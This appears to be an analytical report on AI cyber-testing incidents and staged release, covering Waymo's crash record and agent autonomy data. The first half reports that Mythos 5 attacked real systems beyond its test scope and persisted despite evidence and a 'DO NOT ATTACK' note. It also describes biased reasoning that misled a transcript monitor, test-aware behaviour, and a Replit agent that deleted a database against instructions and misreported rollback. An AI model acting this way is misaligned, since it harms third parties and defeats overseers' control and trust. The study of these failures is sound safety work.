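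Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts Mythos 5's share at 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. That figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this again, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left.

### Did the agents misread the signs?

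In July, Anthropic said the agents attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. The company now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

Still, the agents had some excuse. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that it is in a simulation because its instructions imply it. One sign that it is on the real internet shouldn't change its conclusion. But seven independent signs, each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, would make the real internet more likely than not, because 2⁷ = 128 outweighs the starting odds of 99 to 1. (In practice the signs wouldn't be fully independent, since one very good copy of the internet would explain them all.) Mythos 5 had many chances to see such signs, since almost all of its nearly 1,900 actions came after it had reached the real internet.

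Anthropic showed the results of these actions one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly concluded this in its reasoning after only 1% of actions. This comparison exaggerates the bias, because the copies had to answer the question, while the original model didn't address it 27% of the time. A fairer comparison is how often each judged the evidence to be simulated, which was 72% during the incident and at most 21% for the copies. Part of the remaining difference is justified, because the original model had read the false statement about internet access and the copies hadn't.

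That statement can't explain what happened over time. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after settling on its plan, the model acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might. By the time it published the package, it acknowledged this in hardly any, although more evidence had accumulated that the systems were real.

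Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI asked Mythos 5 whether the software maintainer was real, and identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the answers of the models they tested. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as suspicious. Other answers were circular, claiming that the exercise must have a solution and that the maintainer must therefore be part of the exercise. All the invalid arguments favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. We would expect some imbalance, because the maintainer was real and there were good arguments for saying so. But Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so lack of ability doesn't explain them.

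The internal research model gives the clearest evidence that such beliefs affect actions. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model had recognised a real company. In unaltered replays, the model backed off within ten turns only 5.5% of the time. It backed off every time when the researchers inserted a sentence into its reasoning stating that the setting was real, and never when the inserted sentence stated that the setting was simulated.

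### Or did they carry on regardless?

If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it misread its situation, correcting the mistake should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this by replaying the AISI incident from the point where the model was about to submit its malicious code. On long tasks, the model works from a summary of its earlier work because the full transcript gets too long to keep. The team removed misleading words such as "persona" from that summary and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the agent was on the real internet. A language model without internet access simulated all the replies to the agent's actions.

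With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs, counting preparation as continuing. When the summary also contained a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. For three of them, this mismatch between answers and actions mostly disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real, so its size depends on the question's wording.

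Anthropic found something similar in the package incident. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the situation was real raised the share of replays in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of replays either way. When told plainly that the host was on the public internet and not a copy, it never published the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

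The incidents differed, but the position of the information may also help explain why a single line worked here when 16 additions failed at AISI. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the task's scope immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays. It stopped in only 40% when three turns separated the reminder from the action. AISI's additions were in a summary that also described a plan already under way, so they may have had less influence than a new message.

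Opus 4.7 doesn't fit the first explanation, because its output explicitly described the target as a real company. Information about permission changed its behavior much more than further evidence that the company was real. It acted against the company in about 69% of unaltered replays, and in 67% after the researchers added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in most of those replays the model only read data without changing anything. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

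Some agents would also have stopped if they could. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times. In every replay where Anthropic gave the internal research model a working way to end the task without penalty, the model ended it within four turns of losing its target.

Both explanations probably apply to Mythos 5. The model seems to have pursued the task and accepted whatever reading of its situation let it continue, which both organisations describe as motivated or biased reasoning. Correcting one reading didn't stop it from finding another or ignoring the question. Training was at least part of the cause. Anthropic had left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task can't be done, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for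 the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now calls the omission a mistake. These are Anthropic's findings about its own product, but METR, an independent evaluation group, has agreed to investigate the same incidents.

### When a model suspects a test

After the incidents, AISI moved this kind of testing into full simulation, where a language model plays the network, the websites and the people. Nobody outside can get hurt, but the agent may notice that it is being tested in a simulation. An agent that thinks its surroundings are fake may behave worse than it would in reality, because nothing seems to be at stake, while one that thinks somebody is checking its conduct may behave better.

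Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models on 100 simulated hacking exercises, usually several times each, and counted how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also checked how often a model's reasoning included a statement that the replies it received were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that replies were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
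| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret because the model usually said, correctly, that the replies were fake, and it might be more careful on the real internet. However, Mythos 5 also said that its targets were simulated during the real incidents, so a model can say this while attacking real systems. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI found models stating that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, where the work was real. The AISI team therefore recommends treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that nothing is real.

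The low rates of Anthropic's newer models are uncertain for the opposite reason. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test (a test of its conduct rather than its skill) in only 2% of runs while working on the exercises, but identified one 45% of the time when asked afterwards what the exercise was for. The newer models suspected such a test much more often, and in AISI's replay of the incident this suspicion generally led Opus 5.5 not to attack.

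As a hypothetical example, suppose a model never attacks when it suspects a test and attacks 60% of the time otherwise. If it suspects a test in 95% of simulated runs but only 1% of real tasks of the same kind, it will attack in 3% of the simulated runs and 59% of the real tasks. Nobody has shown that the newer models behave this way. They may really have improved, and the AISI team says it can't tell which explanation is right.

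Anthropic's own simulations gave much higher rates than AISI's test. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 committed at least one severely harmful act in 82%, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Part of the difference is that Anthropic also counted acts such as faking an identity. Its simulator was also set up to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 did worst by a wide margin in both tests, which is probably the most reliable result. Neither test shows how often such acts would happen in ordinary use.

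### What the testers changed

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its internal ones. On 31 August, it confirmed that both outside and internal cyber evaluations now run without internet access by default. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope. The default would not have prevented the four incidents, because those tests were already supposed to be offline. A more useful change is that testers must now verify before every evaluation that the test environment is cut off from the internet.

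They must also check that the task has a solution, and have the model try to escape from the test environment beforehand, under close supervision. A monitor must watch each run and end it if the agent leaves the permitted area. Prompts now have to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim is false, the agent may conclude that what it has found is part of the test, whereas an instruction still applies even if the agent does have access.

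AISI is making similar changes. It is adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and it now requires testers to justify internet access in each case. It is also working on more realistic simulations, because GPT-6 Astra recognised the current ones as simulations so often that the replay of the July incident was uninformative.

A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor. On the package incident, Anthropic ran a monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning kept describing the setting as simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about half.

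## How can a system be released in stages when it cannot be fully tested first?

However good the tests, somebody eventually has to decide whether a system may do real work. They don't have to decide everything at once. In a staged release, a system gets little power or few users at first, and more only if its record so far is good. Suppose a web shop has an AI agent for customers who want to return something. The shop could release it in four stages:

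| Stage | What the agent does | What the shop can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Writes a reply to every real customer, but staff answer as before and nobody sends the agent's version | Whether the agent copes with real messages, and how often it breaks a rule or disagrees with staff |
| Supervised action | Writes replies that go out once an employee approves them | How customers react, and what staff have to correct |
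| Small exposure | Answers 1% of customers alone | What happens when nobody corrects it |
| Wider exposure | Answers 10% of customers, then all of them | Rarer problems, and those that need a crowd, such as a refund trick that customers pass on to one another |

At every stage, the shop also needs a rollback, a way to return to the old system, just as the cooling plants could switch back to their old controller.

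### What shadow running can't reveal

Shadow running is safe because the agent's choices are not carried out, but this also means it provides no evidence about their effects. If the agent proposes a refund and the employee offers a replacement instead, the shop finds out whether the replacement satisfied the customer, but not what the refund would have led to.

Suppose the agent and the staff choose the same action in a share α of cases, and those cases turn out well at a rate s. The agent's own success rate J then lies in the range

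$$\alpha s\;\le\;J\;\le\;\alpha s+(1-\alpha)$$

J is at the lower end of the range if all the agent's choices would have failed in the cases where they disagree, and at the upper end if all would have worked. With 90% agreement and s = 95%, J could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%, and a million more shadow cases wouldn't narrow that range. It helps to have an experienced employee judge the agent's rejected proposals, but their judgment is still an opinion about what would have happened.

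The range is much wider for long tasks. If a return takes ten decisions, with an independent 90% chance of agreement on each, the agent and the employee agree on all ten only about 35% of the time, and J could be anywhere from 33% to 98%. After the first disagreement, the customer's next message is a reply to the employee, so the agent never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes. The shop can learn more by letting the agent's choice take effect in a few randomly selected cases, but this exposes real customers to that choice.

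### A rule for moving up

Nobody knows the agent's failure rate at a stage it hasn't reached. A cautious shop can therefore assume that every action will go wrong from the moment of promotion until someone notices. The lasting damage is then

$$L=r\,T\,h\,q$$

where r is the number of actions per day, T is the number of days until someone notices and stops the agent, h is the worst harm from one action, and q is the share of that harm that nobody can undo. The agent moves up if L is no more than the shop can afford to lose, and if its record at the current stage contains no serious failure that the shop hasn't explained and fixed.

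Suppose the shop can afford to lose $1,000 and has 200 returns a day.

- **Drafting.** An employee reads every draft, so a bad one wastes a minute of their time. L is close to zero, provided that the employee really reads them.
- **Sending.** The worst message promises $50 that the shop doesn't owe. Half the time, a quick correction repairs the damage. Complaints reach the shop within a day, so L = 200 × 1 × $50 × 0.5 = $5,000. That is too much, but the agent could start with 40 customers a day, which brings L down to $1,000.
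- **Paying.** Refunds go up to $400, the money never comes back, and a bookkeeper checks the account once a week. L = 200 × 7 × $400 × 1 = $560,000. With a limit of $50 per refund, 20 refunds a day and a daily check, L is $1,000.

The shop could also hold each payment for two days so the bookkeeper can cancel the wrong ones. This lowers q however often the agent errs. Shortening T or lowering q is usually much easier than proving that failures are rare, which could take hundreds or thousands of trials.

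The formula works badly for harms that nobody should trade against money. If the agent sends one customer's address to another, who turns out to be a violent former partner, the harm is no more acceptable because the agent served only 40 people that day. The shop should make this impossible by denying the agent access to other customers' records. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), on the dangers of its own models, likewise makes separate arguments about reversible and irreversible threats. T can also be very long, for instance when annoyed customers stop buying without complaining.

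Rollback restores the old software but doesn't recover money already lost. It also requires that the old system still works, so a shop that has dismissed its returns staff can't go back to its old process.

### Waymo's record

Driverless cars have the longest record of staged release. Waymo started in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and for years a safety driver sat behind the wheel, ready to take over. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then expanded to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers.)

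The early crash record could not have justified this expansion. Waymo (2023) reported two collisions of the kind people report to the police in its first million miles without a driver, compared with about 3.3 per million miles for human drivers nationally. But two collisions are consistent with a true rate from 0.2 to 7.2 per million miles, so the cars could have been far safer than people or twice as dangerous. Waymo bases each release on a safety case, a structured argument, with test results, that the software is safe enough. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether that process works.

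By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The counts below are calculated from the differences Waymo publishes, and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

| Crashes with | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |

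The improvement was largest at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes between vehicles when 404 were expected. It was smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 when 169 were expected, probably because a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

Waymo's crash counts come from reports that federal rules require. The human figures come from police records and mileage estimates for the same counties, with more weight on the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed journal article, when the total was 56.7 million miles. They work for Waymo, but the company publishes the data so that others can repeat the calculation.

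The human injury count includes a correction for the 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. Without that correction, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes, so the result doesn't depend on it. Other limits matter more for the next stages. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, the cities have hardly any snow, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. The human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating it doesn't prove that Waymo is safer than a careful, sober driver.

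There is much less evidence on deaths. Waymo counts them together with serious injuries, and the three crashes in that category are consistent with a true reduction of 85% to 99%. At the national death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. Even with no deaths, the distance would be just short of the 275 million miles they called for, and those miles are split among many versions of the software.

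IIHS made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver. The researchers read the crash reports, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes, which is close to the figure Waymo got using a different method. The difference varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. The overall result is based on 64 crashes and depends on the researchers' judgement of which ones count. It also relies on Waymo for the mileage, and Waymo's website quotes IIHS's chief research officer under the heading of research partners.

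IIHS mainly criticized the federal reporting system, which requires companies to report their crashes but not their miles. Only Waymo voluntarily reports its miles, so outsiders can't calculate the other companies' crash rates. Without those rates, they can't tell whether a company's safety record justifies its next stage.

Total harm can also grow while the rate of harm falls. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor. The city probably benefited if these trips replaced human driving, but it may not have if they replaced bus rides or walking.

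### How much freedom people give AI agents

With AI agents, users often decide for themselves when to move up a stage. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks by default for approval of each action, but the user can switch this off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions switched it off completely in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

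Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching it and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible for some of them, but the 9% is weak evidence of whether they would notice a dangerous command in time, because people mostly interrupted to supply missing information or corrections, or because the agent was slow or doing too much. A typical turn lasted only 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, which is a long T for an agent that can delete files.

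Approval can be a weak safeguard even when it is switched on. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, reports that users approve 93% of permission requests. Those requests may have been harmless, or people may click without reading. A company could find out by mixing in some requests that nobody should approve. The software developer Simon Willison considers approval fatigue real and prefers Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model decides which actions may go ahead. But he points out that in one comparison, auto mode would not have prevented the action in 11% of the cases.

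Anthropic examined nearly a million individual actions by agents that other companies build on its models. About 80% came from agents with some visible safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a human involved. About 8,000 actions (0.8%) appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are harder to spot. Claude made all these classifications, and Anthropic couldn't see what happened to an action after it left the agent. The figures date from early 2026 or before, and people may let agents do more now.

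An action's type doesn't determine whether it can be undone. A deletion takes an hour to reverse if there is a recent backup, but may end a business if there isn't. In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin reported that a programming agent from Replit had deleted his live database, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent told him that a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. A shop should therefore test its rollback before giving the agent access, and shouldn't rely on the agent's claims about whether it works.

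### Safe because of safeguards, or because of weakness

A clean record at one stage may not carry over to the next. Suppose two payment agents each attempt a forbidden payment in 1% of cases:

| | Safeguards miss the attempt | The attempt would otherwise succeed | Forbidden payments made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 2% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Agent B | 1% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

Agent A's record is good only because it usually fills in the payment form incorrectly. After an upgrade that fixes this, it makes a forbidden payment in one case in 200. The same upgrade changes nothing for agent B, unless it also makes B better at getting past the safeguards. A shop that counts only completed payments can't tell the two agents apart, so it should also count attempts that the safeguards blocked or that failed because the agent made a mistake.

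Large AI companies face the same question about catastrophic harm. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that its models posed a low risk of such harm from misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

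The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing. If anything, its veto makes the criticism more credible, because any pressure would have been towards a milder verdict.

If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, each more capable model needs a new decision and shouldn't start at the stage its predecessor reached. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied in part on the argument from weakness, which becomes less convincing as models improve. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic lists the possibility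 that capabilities change suddenly with scale among its report's limitations.

### The public as test subjects

A staged release makes the public part of an experiment. Unlike a Waymo's passenger, the cyclist in the next lane hasn't chosen to take part. If a programmer switches off approvals for an agent and it deletes other people's records, those people had no say in the decision. The company earns the money if the release goes well, but strangers bear part of the harm if it doesn't. Medical researchers normally need patients' informed consent and an ethics committee's approval to try a new drug, while a software company can usually release a system without either.

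Simulators, paired trials and shadow running all provide some evidence, so the usual reply that only real exposure can provide it is too strong. But none of them can show what happens when a system acts among people and in conditions that nobody thought to test. Finding that out requires some real exposure. Even independent reviewers use the evidence it provides. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) would have expressed less confidence about Claude Opus 4.6 if the model hadn't already been in public use. That evidence wasn't available when the model was released, however, and a few weeks without visible problems can't rule out harms that take longer to appear.

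Another reply, for driverless cars, is that waiting also hurts people. By Waymo's count, its cars had 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have had 93. Most of the people spared hadn't agreed to anything either. I think this is the best defence of Waymo's expansion, but it was much weaker in 2020, when nobody could know the result. It also doesn't apply to a refund agent, because customers are rarely harmed while a human handles their returns.

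The need for evidence justifies only as much exposure as the evidence requires. A company that has learned what it can from 1% of its customers can't use the need to learn to justify moving to 100% the next day. It can also take on more of the risk by starting with volunteers, deciding beforehand which events will trigger a rollback, and paying for damage without making the injured person prove who was at fault. Volunteers are rarely typical, as the office shop showed, so at some point the company still has to try the system with people who didn't volunteer. They can't each give consent, just as pedestrians can't approve each car on the road. A city or a regulator can decide on their behalf, but only if it can see both the harms and how many miles or actions they occurred over.
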